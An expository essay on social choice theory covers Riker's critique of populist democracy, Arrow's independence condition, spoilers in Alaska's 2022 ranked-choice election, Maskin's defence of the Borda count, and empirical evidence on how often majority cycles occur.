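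Riker also thought the result could not be taken at face value even after a community had settled on a rule. Politicians can arrange the agenda, introduce a new option to break up a majority, or vote against their real preferences. He argued that because this manipulation is frequent and outsiders cannot identify it, the outcomes of voting are "meaningless and uninterpretable". On this view, populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty".

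In the view he called liberalism, elections only have to let voters remove officials they dislike. Voters don't have to express a common will.

### Which premise the replies deny

The most common reply is to dispute how often cycles occur. The political theorist Gerry Mackie argues that they are rare in real politics, which would leave agenda-setters with little to exploit. Others expect public discussion to remove or prevent cycles, but Ingham finds no good theoretical reason or solid evidence that it does. He also points out that these replies sometimes don't challenge Riker's inference that frequent cycles would make the popular will meaningless.

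Bet On It's *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy* objects that Riker takes the possibility that someone manipulated a result to show that nobody can know anything from any result. Voting rules also don't always disagree. In the original example of a cycle, plurality rule elects A with 45 first places, instant-runoff voting elects A by 70 to 30 after eliminating C, and the Borda count elects A too. Riker could reply that 55 of the 100 voters still prefer C to A, so the agreement of three rules does not make A the people's will. But when all 100 prefer B to D, "the people prefer B to D" has a clear meaning, however the other options are ranked.

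Jules Coleman, a philosopher of law, and the political scientist John Ferejohn replied in 1986 that Riker had misdescribed what a populist needs to believe. They argued that a vote can be a judgement about which policy serves the common good, and that there can be a right answer regardless of how votes are counted. A voting rule is then a fallible way of finding that answer. Two rules may disagree even though one policy is better, just as two thermometers may disagree about the temperature of a room, so disagreement among rules does not show that there is no right answer.

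In *The Reception of Social Choice Theory By Democratic Theory*, Mackie (2006) calls people who defend voting in this way epistemic democrats. They can appeal to another result of Condorcet's, the jury theorem. If 101 people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. This reply works best when there is a fact to discover, such as which of two flood defences will hold. It is weaker when people are dividing a budget and each wants a larger share, because there may be no correct division.

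Other defenders of democracy give up the idea of a popular will but deny that a vote's authority depends on one. They hold that a decision binds people because each had an equal say in it. DBx similarly holds that democracy exists to give each individual a say, and that there is no will of the people to discover. The pluralists in Mackie's survey go further and welcome cycles, much as Buchanan did. But giving everyone an equal say does not settle who should control the agenda. In the original example, every ballot counts equally in all three orders of voting, yet each order produces a different winner. A defence based on fair procedure therefore has to include a fair way of deciding what comes to a vote and when.

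Riker falls back on elections as a way to remove bad rulers, but this also requires votes to carry some information. Coleman and Ferejohn objected that if results are meaningless, so is the dismissal of an official. Suppose A, B and C are candidates and A holds office. A loses to C by 55 to 45, but A would have beaten B, and B would have beaten C, so the defeat doesn't show that A governed badly. By contrast, an official whom a majority ranks last loses to any single opponent. Riker can say that he wants elections only to protect against officials like her. But then results do carry some information about what a majority wants, and the protection depends on the voting rule, since plurality rule can elect a candidate whom most voters rank last.

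Ingham argues that the paradoxes are a bigger problem for Riker's liberalism than for the populism Riker attacked. If citizens only elect representatives, their government needs some way of responding to their preferences. When there is no Condorcet winner, any account of how it responds has at least one of three unwelcome consequences: the government treats citizens unequally, it sometimes chooses y when everyone prefers x, or it sometimes switches from x to y after more people come to prefer x to y. In a popular assembly or a referendum, citizens make the policy themselves, so nobody has to explain how a government should follow a popular will that may not exist. Ingham concludes that if Riker is right about the popular will, his argument supports direct democracy.

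## Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Most voting rules in use produce a consistent ranking at every profile, so they must break one of Arrow's other conditions, and usually they break independence. In the original example of a cycle, 45 voters rank A, B, C, another 30 rank B, C, A, and 25 rank C, A, B. Suppose that everyone who doesn't already have B in last place moves it there. The 45 now rank A, C, B and the other 55 rank C, A, B. Nobody has changed their mind about A and C, yet three common rules reverse the order of the two:

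| Rule | Original ballots | B last on every ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A 45, C 25 | A 45, C 55 |
| Instant runoff | C goes out first, then A beats B by 70 to 30 | C wins at once with 55 first places |
| Borda count | A 115, C 80 | A 145, C 155 |

On the original ballots, B has 30 first places and 105 Borda points, so all three rules elect A. After the change, all three elect C. Independence forbids this reversal. Whether this requirement is reasonable depends on whether people's opinions of B are relevant to the choice between A and C.

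### Three conditions with one name

Arrow's condition keeps the options fixed and varies the ballots. People often confuse it with a condition that keeps everyone's preferences fixed and varies the list of options. Under that second condition, if a candidate withdraws and officials recount the ballots without her, the remaining candidates should finish in the same order. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) treats the two conditions as equivalent and measures how far five voting rules satisfy them by removing candidates from real ballots.

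A rule that keeps the remaining candidates in the same order whenever others withdraw must meet Arrow's condition, but the converse is false. Under such a rule, removing everyone except x and y doesn't change which of them is ahead, so their order can depend only on how people rank those two. But suppose a committee takes pairwise majority votes when it has three options and lets its chairman decide when it has two. This procedure meets Arrow's condition in both cases. Yet if C leads A by 55 to 45 and the chairman prefers A, C loses to A once B withdraws. Arrow's condition permits this because it doesn't compare lists of different lengths.

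Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, connects the two ideas by treating a candidate who doesn't run as if every voter ranked them last. That works for the three rules in the table, since recounting without B puts C ahead of A under all of them.

Another condition with the same name concerns a single chooser who faces different menus. Someone who picks fish from a menu of fish, chicken and lamb should still pick fish when the lamb runs out. John Nash's theory of bargaining uses a condition of this kind. Anyone who keeps to one ranking and always takes the highest available option satisfies it. The Borda count violates Arrow's condition, but a group that uses it can satisfy this one by computing its ranking once from the full ballots and keeping to it. A then stays ahead of C whether or not B is available.

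### The dead candidate and the unobservable preference

Arrow supported his condition with the case of a candidate who dies after the vote. He thought the group should delete the dead candidate's name from every ballot and choose among the survivors using the preferences that remain. If B dies, the remaining preferences favour C over A by 55 to 45, but a Borda ordering computed before the death would make A the winner.

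In Arrow's example, a candidate's death shortens the list of options but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, changes nobody's preferences. The example therefore involves only one preference profile, while Arrow's condition compares two. The philosopher Bengt Hansson concluded in 1973 that Arrow had confused his condition with another, though others have defended Arrow.

The example supports the condition if we add Arrow's own picture of a community that settles its ordering once and then takes the highest available option. Because B may become unavailable, the ordering must already rank A and C as the ballots would without B. Two profiles that are identical once B is removed must therefore give the same order of A and C, as independence requires. Someone who doesn't share this picture can recount after the death, and the Borda count will then elect C as well.

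Arrow didn't claim that the case for the principle was conclusive. In 1952 he wrote that the essential argument for it was "its direct appeal to intuition", and in 1967 he called it "stricter than desirable", according to *Preference Aggregation*, a set of Stanford University course slides. By then he was stressing a practical benefit, that the principle spares a group from collecting limitless information about options it cannot have.

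In the 1963 edition of his book, Arrow had made a related argument about evidence. He said a rule should use only people's preferences among the available options, because ideally one could observe those, but nobody could observe preferences among unavailable ones.

Mackie replies that this argument justifies excluding much less than the condition excludes. George W. Bush, Al Gore and Ralph Nader all ran for president in 2000. Voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln were irrelevant to the choice between Bush and Gore, since Lincoln was not a candidate. But Nader was on the ballot, and voters' preferences about him were as observable as those about Bush and Gore. Arrow's condition excludes preferences about both Lincoln and Nader when ranking Bush against Gore. Mackie concludes that the condition is "not adequately justified in the abstract", so its defenders need a reason to ignore preferences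 even about candidates who are running.

### Spoilers, and Alaska in 2022

One reason to require independence of irrelevant alternatives is that without it, a losing candidate can change who wins. Alaska held its first ranked-choice election on 16 August 2022, to fill the US House seat left vacant by Don Young's death. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. Peltola received 75,799 first-choice votes, Palin 58,973 and Begich 53,810, so Begich was eliminated. Of his ballots, 15,467 went to Peltola and 27,053 to Palin, while 11,290 named no second choice. Peltola then beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026.

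The state later released the ballot records, from which Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, worked out how each pair of candidates would have fared alone:

| Contest | Votes | Winner's share |
|---|---|---|
| Begich against Palin | 101,217 to 63,618 | 61.4% |
| Begich against Peltola | 87,859 to 79,451 | 52.5% |
| Peltola against Palin | 91,266 to 86,026 | 51.5% |

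Clelland (2023) independently reached the same totals in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*. Begich was the Condorcet winner but finished last. Palin would have lost to either opponent head-to-head, but without her Begich would have beaten Peltola. Graham-Squire and McCune therefore call her a spoiler, meaning a losing candidate whose removal changes the winner. Palin would also have been a spoiler under plurality rule, since Peltola had the most first-place votes.

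The comparison between Begich and Peltola assumes that voters would have had the same preferences in a race without Palin. It also leaves out 21,272 voters who ranked only Palin. About 70% of them would have had to prefer Peltola to overturn Begich's lead over her. Among Palin's supporters who named a second choice, about 90% chose Begich, so a reversal seems unlikely.

A rule that satisfied independence would have avoided this spoiler effect, because moving Palin to the bottom of every ballot doesn't change any voter's order of Begich and Peltola. The Borda count violates independence but still elects Begich on the same ballots, with about 211,600 points to Peltola's 187,000, if the two candidates missing from a one-name ballot share its remaining point.

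No rule that follows the majority when only two options are left can prevent every spoiler. Suppose such a rule elects A in the original example of a cycle. If B withdraws, C beats A, so B is a spoiler. If the rule elects B, then C is the spoiler, because A would beat B without C. If it elects C, the spoiler is A. Alaska's ballots contained no cycle, so a better rule could have prevented the spoiler effect there. Avoiding spoilers is a good reason to prefer some rules to others, but it cannot justify insisting on independence at every profile.

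### Strategic voting

Independence might also make it harder for voters to gain by misreporting their preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example with the Borda count. One voter ranks four options A, B, C, D, and two others rank them B, A, C, D. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places, B beats A by 8 to 7. If the first voter insincerely moves B to last place, B falls to 6 points and A wins. Borda reportedly answered this objection by saying that he meant his scheme for honest people.

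The trick works because B's score depends on where the voter puts C and D. She ranks A above B either way, so a rule that satisfied independence would not let her change their order. The political scientist Iain McLean argues for this reason that voting rules should satisfy the condition: "Take out [I] and you have gross manipulability", where I stands for independence.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s, limits this argument. It concerns social choice functions that always pick a single winner, whatever rankings people submit. If such a function is strategy-proof, meaning that nobody can ever gain by misreporting, and at least three options can each win under some set of rankings, then the same voter's favourite among those options always wins.

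The result follows from Arrow's theorem. Let f be a strategy-proof function under which any of three or more options can win, and assume that rankings have no ties. Suppose x wins, and one voter then changes her ballot without moving any option from below x to above it. Then x must still win. Suppose some y won instead. If her old ranking had y above x, a voter who sincerely held it would gain by submitting the new one. Otherwise both rankings have x above y, and a voter who sincerely held the new one would gain by submitting the old. An option everyone ranks first must therefore win, since it wins at some profile and keeps winning as voters move it to the top.

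We can now use f to build a collective ranking. To compare x and y, move both to the top of every ballot, keeping each voter's order of the two, and place the winner higher. No third option can win, because it would go on winning after everyone moved x into first place. The resulting ranking has the properties that Arrow's theorem requires:

- It meets independence, because rearranging the options below x and y cannot change which of the two wins.
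- It meets Pareto, because if everyone prefers x to y, the move puts x first on every ballot.
- It contains no cycle, because if we move x, y and z to the top together, whichever wins also beats each of the others separately.

Arrow's theorem implies that the collective ranking has a dictator. If f elected w instead of the dictator's favourite t, w would still win after voters moved w and t to the top. The collective ranking would then place w above t, which is impossible because the dictator prefers t. So f always elects the dictator's favourite.

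Every rule that has at least three possible winners, no such dictator and no element of chance can be manipulated, so McLean's argument cannot be that independence prevents manipulation. When the committee votes on its options two at a time, each vote depends only on the two options before it, yet in the earlier case with option D, the 25 members who ranked C first did better by voting against C. Independence removes one means of manipulation, but if a group keeps independence and gives up the collective ordering, its members may use another.

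### Fairness and the swapped baskets

The economist Marc Fleurbaey objects that independence excludes information a group needs to be fair. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia recounts, Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. Call this allocation S, and let T be the allocation after Bob gives Ann one apple and one orange. Both are selfish and want more fruit, so Ann prefers T and Bob prefers S. An allocation is envy-free if neither would rather have the other's basket.

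Suppose Ann and Bob both find the two baskets in S equally good. S is then envy-free, but in T both agree that Bob has the worse basket, which is a reason to rank S above T. Now suppose they find the two baskets in T equally good and agree that Ann has the worse one in S, which is a reason to rank T above S. Ann's and Bob's preferences between S and T are the same in the two cases, so independence requires the group to rank S and T the same way in both.

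To tell which arrangement is fair, we need to know how they rank other allocations, in which they swap baskets. These are ordinary rankings, so we can learn them by asking Ann whether she would trade, without measuring how strongly anyone feels. Fleurbaey recommends a weaker condition, which lets the group's ranking of two options also depend on which other options each person finds exactly as good as either of them. His example is persuasive for dividing goods but less so for elections, because voters can't swap candidates.

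### Maskin's weaker condition

Maskin's objection does apply to elections. He argues that where voters rank a third option is evidence of how strongly they prefer one of the other two. In the original example, the 45 voters who prefer A to C put B between them, while none of the 55 who prefer C to A do. Under the Borda count, each of the 45 adds two points to A's lead over C and each of the 55 subtracts one, so A wins by 35. If B moves to last place on every ballot, each voter gives their preferred option only a one-point advantage over the other, and C leads A by 10.

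Suppose an observer knows how someone ranks three options, A, B and C, but has no other information that distinguishes them. The observer should expect a larger difference in satisfaction between A and C when B ranks between them, because the gap between first and last place is the sum of the two gaps between neighbours. If satisfaction with each option were an independent random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap would be one half between first and last place and one quarter between neighbours. The ratio could differ under other assumptions, so the gap is probably larger when B ranks between A and C, but not necessarily twice as large.

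Arrow meant to exclude this kind of inference. In a passage that Mackie quotes in *Is democracy meaningless?*, a chapter of *Democracy Defended* (2003), Arrow says that his conditions rule out comparing people's utilities either directly or "by comparison with other alternative social states". The dispute is therefore partly about whether a group should use evidence of how strongly people hold their preferences, even when their rankings supply it.

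Maskin replaces independence with a modified condition. The group must rank x and y the same way in two profiles if each voter keeps the same order of x and y, and the same number of options between them, from one profile to the other. The Borda count satisfies this condition because the number of options between x and y determines how many more points a ballot gives the higher-ranked of the two.

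Plurality rule and instant-runoff voting violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, as the Alaska ballots show. If the 34,049 voters who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola third had moved Palin to last, Begich would still have ranked above Peltola on those ballots. But Begich would have had 87,859 first places to Peltola's 75,799, and both rules would have elected him instead of Peltola.

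Maskin proves that, for a population so large that no single vote matters and rankings without ties, the Borda count is the only social welfare function that meets the modified condition and unrestricted domain together with the following:

- The rule treats all voters alike and all options alike.
- If x rises relative to y on some ballots, x does not fall relative to y in the result, and if the two were tied and a share of voters switches from y to x, x moves ahead.
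- If several separate groups of voters each produce the same ranking without ties, its top option also comes top when they vote together.
- The result is continuous, so if x ranks at least as high as y at profiles ever closer to a given one, it does so at that profile too.

A special case shows how the proof begins. Suppose that one third of the voters rank A, B, C, one third rank B, C, A and one third rank C, A, B. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A yields the same ballots. A rule that treats options and voters equally and places A above B must therefore also place B above C and C above A. Since that would be a cycle, all three must tie. A therefore ties with B when exactly two thirds of voters prefer A, and moves ahead when more than two thirds do. The same holds for B against C and for C against A. In the original example, 70% prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, but only 55% prefer C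 to A, so the group ranking is A, B, C, as under the Borda count.

If those three rankings are the only ones that can occur, the order in which a voter ranks two options also determines how many options lie between them. Maskin's condition is then equivalent to Arrow's, and the Borda count meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain, even though majority voting can still produce cycles.

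Later work has reduced the number of assumptions. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite populations by requiring that small changes in voters' preferences not affect the outcome too much. For three options, Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, found rules far from the Borda count that satisfy the modified condition alone. For four or more options and finitely many voters, however, he proves in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) that only three rules satisfy the modified condition, unrestricted domain and equal treatment of voters and options: the Borda count, the reversed Borda count, and a permanent tie among all the options. Pareto excludes the last two.

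### What a third option should be allowed to change

Maskin says his condition still rules out spoilers, but by "spoiler" he means only a candidate who changes the order of two others by rising from last place to first on some ballots. Under Graham-Squire and McCune's broader definition, the Borda count has spoilers too. In the earlier example, 60 voters rank X, Y, Z and 40 rank Y, Z, X. If Y's supporters nominated Z, whom every voter likes slightly less than Y, the Borda count would elect Y, although X would have won by 60 votes to 40 without Z.

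Z's position between Y and X on 40 ballots is no evidence of how strongly those voters dislike X, since everyone regards Z as a slightly worse Y. Maskin's observer could justifiably infer intensity only because he had no information that distinguished the options. Maskin defends that assumption by arguing that a society often chooses its voting rule long before it knows what the options will be. But once the rule is known, parties can choose their nominees to exploit it, and an observer who knows this can no longer treat the options as interchangeable.

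*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) proposes a different weakening of independence, called Coherent IIA. Roughly, it lets other candidates affect a comparison only through the majority cycles they help to create. Together with five further conditions, it singles out a method called Split Cycle, which ignores the narrowest majority in each cycle. In the original example, the narrowest majority is C's win over A, so A is the only unbeaten option and Split Cycle agrees with the Borda count. In the contest with Z there is no cycle, so X's majority of 60 to 40 stands, and Y's supporters gain nothing by nominating Z.

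## How often real preferences produce the conflict

Ties aside, pairwise majority voting gives a consistent ranking unless the majorities form a cycle, so its practical value depends on how often people's preferences produce cycles.

### Options on a line

In 1948 Duncan Black described a kind of preference that rules out cycles. Suppose the five members of a club are choosing an annual fee of £10, £20, £30, £40 or £50. Their favourites are £10, £20, £30, £50 and £50, and each member likes a fee less the further it is above or below their favourite. Black called such preferences single-peaked, because a graph of a member's satisfaction against the fee has one peak.

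The median favourite, £30, beats every other fee. Members who favour £10, £20 and £30 vote for it over £40 or £50, and those who favour £30, £50 and £50 vote for it over £10 or £20. This result, now known as the median voter theorem, holds for any odd number of voters. If the club removes £30, preferences over the remaining fees are still single-peaked, so one of those fees beats the rest. Repeating this step gives a complete majority ranking, provided no member is indifferent between two fees. Members can disagree sharply about the right fee, as long as they see the fees in the same order along the line.

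When three options lie on a line, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last. In the original example of a cycle, 30 voters rank A last, 25 rank B last and 45 rank C last, so no ordering of the three on a line makes everyone's preferences single-peaked.

Even a few voters whose preferences are not single-peaked can produce a cycle. Suppose 49 voters rank A, B, C, another 49 rank B, C, A, and two rank C, A, B. All but those two have single-peaked preferences on a line with B in the middle. Yet A beats B by 51 to 49, B beats C by 98 to 2, and C beats A by 51 to 49.

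A majority cycle requires an unusual balance of rankings. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, then more voters must rank the candidates A, B, C than C, B, A, more must rank them B, C, A than A, C, B, and more must rank them C, A, B than B, A, C. The first requirement follows from adding A's margin over B to B's margin over C. Each voter who ranks A, B, C adds two to the total, each voter with the reverse ranking subtracts two, and all other voters add nothing. Since the total is positive, the first group must be larger than the second. The same argument gives the other two requirements. If B is a centrist, the third requires more voters to rank C, A, B, with the centrist last, than B, A, C, with the centrist first. This is unlikely if most voters judge candidates by their distance on a left–right scale.

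### Options on a map

Black's result fails when the options differ in two or more ways. Suppose three villages are choosing a site for a hospital. Easton is 10 km east of Ashby, and Norton is 10 km north of Ashby. Each village has one vote and wants the hospital as near as possible. The hospital is first planned for a site 3 km east and 3 km north of Ashby, and a chairman then proposes four alternatives in turn:

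| Site, measured from Ashby | Distance to Ashby | To Easton | To Norton | Villages in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 km east, 3 km north | 4.2 km | 7.6 km | 7.6 km | (original plan) |
| 6 km east, 6 km north | 8.5 km | 7.2 km | 7.2 km | Easton, Norton |
| 6 km east, 5 km south | 7.8 km | 6.4 km | 16.2 km | Ashby, Easton |
| 5 km west, 5 km south | 7.1 km | 15.8 km | 15.8 km | Ashby, Norton |
| 14 km east, 14 km north | 19.8 km | 14.6 km | 14.6 km | Easton, Norton |

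Each proposal beats the one before it by two votes to one, but the final site is much further from every village than the originally planned site.

Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that a chairman in this position can reach any point on the map and return to the start, unless some point is unbeaten. Charles Plott had shown in 1967 that an unbeaten point requires a special symmetry. With an odd number of voters, for instance, one voter's favourite site must be at that point and the others' favourites must pair off in opposite directions from it. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, call this condition highly unlikely in large national elections. Norman Schofield showed in 1978 that, with enough dimensions, the path can consist of small steps. Political scientists often call these results the chaos theorem.

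The theorem assumes that any point on the map can be put to a vote, that the chairman knows everyone's preferences and controls the agenda, and that voters choose the nearer site each time without looking ahead. It proves that a path exists, but not that a group will follow it. An election with a few fixed candidates violates the first assumption. If the hospital had to be in one of the three villages, for example, Ashby would beat each of the others by two votes to one.

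### If every ranking were equally likely

Theorists have often estimated the frequency of cycles by assuming that each voter independently picks a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. They call this model the impartial culture. With three voters and three options, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, so the probability of a cycle is 5.6%.

For a large electorate, we can find the rate from the chance that A beats both B and C. Ranking A first helps it in both contests, ranking it last hurts it in both, and ranking it second helps it in one and hurts it in the other. Each happens a third of the time, so the correlation between A's two margins is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The margins approximately follow a normal distribution, so the chance that both are positive is 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/2π, or about 30.4%. B and C have the same chance, and at most one option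 can beat both others, so some option does so 91.2% of the time. The other 8.8% of elections have no Condorcet winner.

*Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) derives the limiting probability of a Condorcet winner as the number of voters grows, for any number of options, and finds that the limit is very accurate even for modest odd numbers of voters. The share of elections without a Condorcet winner rises to about 18% with four options, 25% with five and nearly half with ten. *Condorcet Winner Probabilities* proves that this share rises with each added option and approaches 100%. With three voters, according to *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner* (2025), the chance of a Condorcet winner falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of options, so a hundred times as many options make a winner about a tenth as likely.

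The impartial culture is a poor model of an electorate because it makes every contest nearly a tie. With a million voters, the typical margin between two options is about 1,000 votes, or 0.1% of the total, and cycles arise because chance decides such close contests. If each voter instead had a 51% chance of preferring A to B, and the same chance of preferring A to C, A's expected lead in each contest would be 20,000 votes, and A would almost certainly be the Condorcet winner.

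Departures from the model can also make cycles more common. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) corrects the belief that equally likely rankings are the worst case. If every voter picked at random from only the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, about two thirds would prefer A to B, two thirds B to C and two thirds C to A, so a large electorate would almost certainly produce a cycle. The 8.8% figure is therefore neither an estimate for real elections nor an upper limit. In a large electorate, the frequency of cycles depends on voters' actual patterns of preference.

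### The record from ballots

Van Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, reviewed studies of 265 elections, large and small, and found the paradox in 25 of them, or 9.4%. This is close to the rate predicted under the impartial culture assumption, but the match is probably a coincidence, since researchers are more likely to write up an election with a cycle than one without. Van Deemen concluded that the paradox's practical importance was still unsettled.

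Studies of whole collections of ballots reduce this bias. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, looked for Condorcet winners in four collections:

| Collection | Elections | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, ranked ballots | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 0 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 5,884 (26.4%) |

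Of the 1,936 elections in the first three collections, 16 (0.8%) have no Condorcet winner. The collections average five to seven candidates per election, and for that many candidates the impartial culture model predicts no Condorcet winner in about 25% to 37% of elections.

The online polls are much smaller. Those that have a Condorcet winner average 33 ballots and nine options. In groups this small, a tie can also leave a poll without a Condorcet winner, so not all of the 5,884 cases are cycles. Andrew Myers, who runs the polling service, examined an earlier set of 10,354 polls. He found cycles in 17% of those with at least 10 votes, but only 2.1% of those with at least 100 and 1.2% of those with at least 300.

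What is being ranked also matters. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a varied collection of rankings, including Formula 1 seasons and the Tour de France. About 86% had an option that beat all the others, but the figure was only 37% for rankings of cities, which have no obvious equivalent of the left–right scale.

### Minneapolis, 2021

One of the two American cycles occurred in the November 2021 election for the Ward 2 seat on the Minneapolis city council. McCune and McCune (2021), in *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election*, called it the first known American political election without a Condorcet winner. Two of the five candidates had little support. The ballots give these results for the other three:

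| Contest | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Yusra Arab against Cam Gordon | 4,324 to 4,098 | 226 |
| Cam Gordon against Robin Worlobah | 3,708 to 3,635 | 73 |
| Robin Worlobah against Yusra Arab | 4,056 to 4,037 | 19 |

Instant-runoff voting eliminated Gordon and elected Worlobah. Arab requested a recount, and officials examined all 9,799 ballots before confirming Worlobah as the winner (City of Minneapolis, *2021 City Council Ward 2 election results*, 2021). If ten voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had preferred Arab instead, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner.

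The cycle also depends on how we treat incomplete ballots. Of the 8,915 ballots that rank any of the three, 2,887 rank only one. On the other 6,028, Worlobah beats both opponents and Gordon beats Arab, so there is no cycle. But if we assume that voters who ranked only one of the three would have split between the other two in the same proportions as other voters with the same favourite, the cycle remains, with margins of about 183, 217 and 175 instead of 226, 73 and 19. We can't tell from the ballots alone whether Ward 2's voters had cyclic majority preferences or left too many blanks.

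The second American cycle came in a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. Pecolia Manigo beat Mike Hutchinson by 46 votes, Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299, and Resnick beat Manigo by 557. As in Minneapolis, at least one of the margins was very small.

### Surveys in 59 countries

Most national elections don't use ranked ballots, so Barbaro and Kurella used surveys taken after 253 elections between 1996 and 2021. Voters rated how much they liked each main party or candidate on an 11-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella converted these scores into rankings for 424,413 people and calculated every pairwise majority.

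They found a Condorcet winner in all 212 parliamentary elections and in 40 of 41 presidential elections. The exception was Peru in 2011. To allow for sampling error, they drew 10,000 new samples from each survey's respondents. Even for Peru, about 74% of these samples gave a consistent ranking, and the cycle disappeared when they weighted the original sample to correct for under-represented voters. They also checked every set of three parties or candidates, including those ranked below the winner, and found cycles in 5 of 8,099.

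The Dutch election of 2017 shows why close contests need not produce cycles. D66, a centrist party, beat the conservative VVD by 342 respondents to 327, and the VVD beat GreenLeft by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would have created a cycle, because D66 also beat GreenLeft. But only 50 of the 938 respondents held the ranking that contributes to both reversals, with GreenLeft first, the VVD second and D66 third. Adding people with other rankings would usually help reverse one result but leave the other unchanged or strengthen it.

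Barbaro and Kurella needed three dimensions to describe voters' ratings of the parties in 49% of the elections, and two in another 34%. Voters' preferences therefore often met the conditions for chaos, but voters were choosing among a few parties, not every possible policy position. Distance on the left–right scale still strongly predicted how much people liked a party.

According to Barbaro and Kurella, Desai and Kalandrakis studied 196 parliamentary elections and found that most had no party that clearly beat all the others, though every election had at least one party that no other party beat. *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting in a Large Electorate* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001) reports a cycle in a poll of Danish voters' preferred prime minister. Cycles can therefore occur in a large electorate, but the evidence suggests they are rare when voters choose among established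 parties or national candidates.

### Preferences that elections don't record

This evidence comes from a selected set of elections and candidates. Plurality ballots record only first choices, so most past elections cannot be checked for cycles. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) notes that the growing supply of ranked ballots comes from places such as Australia, Scotland and the United States. Before anyone votes, parties have also chosen nominees, and potential candidates have decided whether to run. The ballots would not show a cycle among potential candidates if one of them did not run.

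Legislatures face a different kind of choice, because their members can write new options. The clearest case is dividing a fixed sum of money when each member wants as much as possible for his or her own district. In any division among three or more districts, some district receives money, and every other member would vote for a proposal to take that money and share it among all the other districts. Every division therefore loses to another, so there is never a Condorcet winner. Legislators rarely divide money in exactly this way, but budgets contain many similar decisions.

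Cycles are harder to detect in legislatures than in elections because members vote on only some of the possible pairs of options, and researchers have to infer how they would have voted on the rest. William Riker inferred a cycle behind the 1846 votes in the House of Representatives on the Wilmot Proviso, a proposal to ban slavery in territory acquired from Mexico. Critics have objected that such cases rely on speculation about members' preferences. We therefore know much less about cycles in legislatures than in elections, although the theory gives more reason to expect them in legislatures.

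### Measuring the degree of failure

Majority voting fails by producing cycles, but comparing it with other rules requires a measure that also covers failures of independence. In *The probability of violating Arrow's conditions* (2020), Keith Dougherty and Jac Heckelman asked how often different rules violate Arrow's requirements, not just whether they ever do. Sana and colleagues describe this work as analyzing how often violations occur on simulated or real profiles.

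How often the conflict arises depends heavily on what counts as a violation, because independence compares two profiles. Suppose a rule violates independence at a profile if it would order some pair differently at another profile in which each voter ranks that pair as before. With three voters and three options, the Borda count then fails at 210 of the 216 profiles, all except the six in which the voters agree completely. Majority voting fails to give a consistent ranking at only 12. But this definition treats a profile as a failure even if only an extreme rearrangement of the ballots would change the result.

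Sana and colleagues instead measure the size of the failure on the actual ballots. They remove each candidate in turn, recompute the ranking, and count how many pairs of remaining candidates change order. The score is 1 minus the total number of changes divided by the maximum possible. In the original example of a cycle, the Borda count ranks A first, B second and C third. Removing A or C doesn't change the order of the other two, but removing B puts C above A. One of three possible reversals occurs, so the score is 2/3.

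Their second score measures respect for majorities. For each pair, they find the share of voters who agree with the group's order, and they call the lowest share M. The score is M/(1 − M), or 1 if M is at least one half. In the same example, only 45% agree with placing A above C, so the score is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. The score is 0 if the group reverses a unanimous preference. In these terms, Arrow's theorem is that only a dictatorship always scores 1 on the first measure and above 0 on the second.

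Sana and colleagues applied both measures to the 1,070 Scottish elections, and the Borda count scored highest most often. In one ward in Renfrewshire in 2022, it scored 0.93 for independence and 1 for majorities, while plurality rule scored 0.80 and 0.44. The score of 0.44 means that plurality rule ordered some pair of candidates against the wishes of about 69% of voters. These elections were meant to fill several seats, not to rank all the candidates. Sana and colleagues also caution that high scores don't make a rule fair, since a council may need to represent minorities as well as majorities.

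### How close to perfect a rule can come

Gil Kalai studied rules that meet independence and treat the options alike. He showed in 2002 that if there are three options and all rankings without ties are equally likely, no such rule can give every voter a say and produce inconsistent rankings only once in a million profiles.

Such a rule determines the answers to three yes-or-no questions: does the group prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A? A cycle occurs when all three answers are the same. Yes counts as +1 and no as −1. If any two answers have correlation c, the chance of avoiding a cycle is 3/4 − 3c/4, which equals 1 only when c is −1/3.

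A single voter's answers have exactly this correlation, −1/3, because a consistent person never gives the same answer to all three questions. Kalai showed that the correlation between a group's answers can't be more negative, and that it reaches −1/3 only if the rule always follows one voter or always reverses one voter. He also proved that a rule with a correlation close to −1/3 must agree with one of those rules at nearly every profile. For majority voting in a large electorate, c is about −0.216, which again gives 91.2%.

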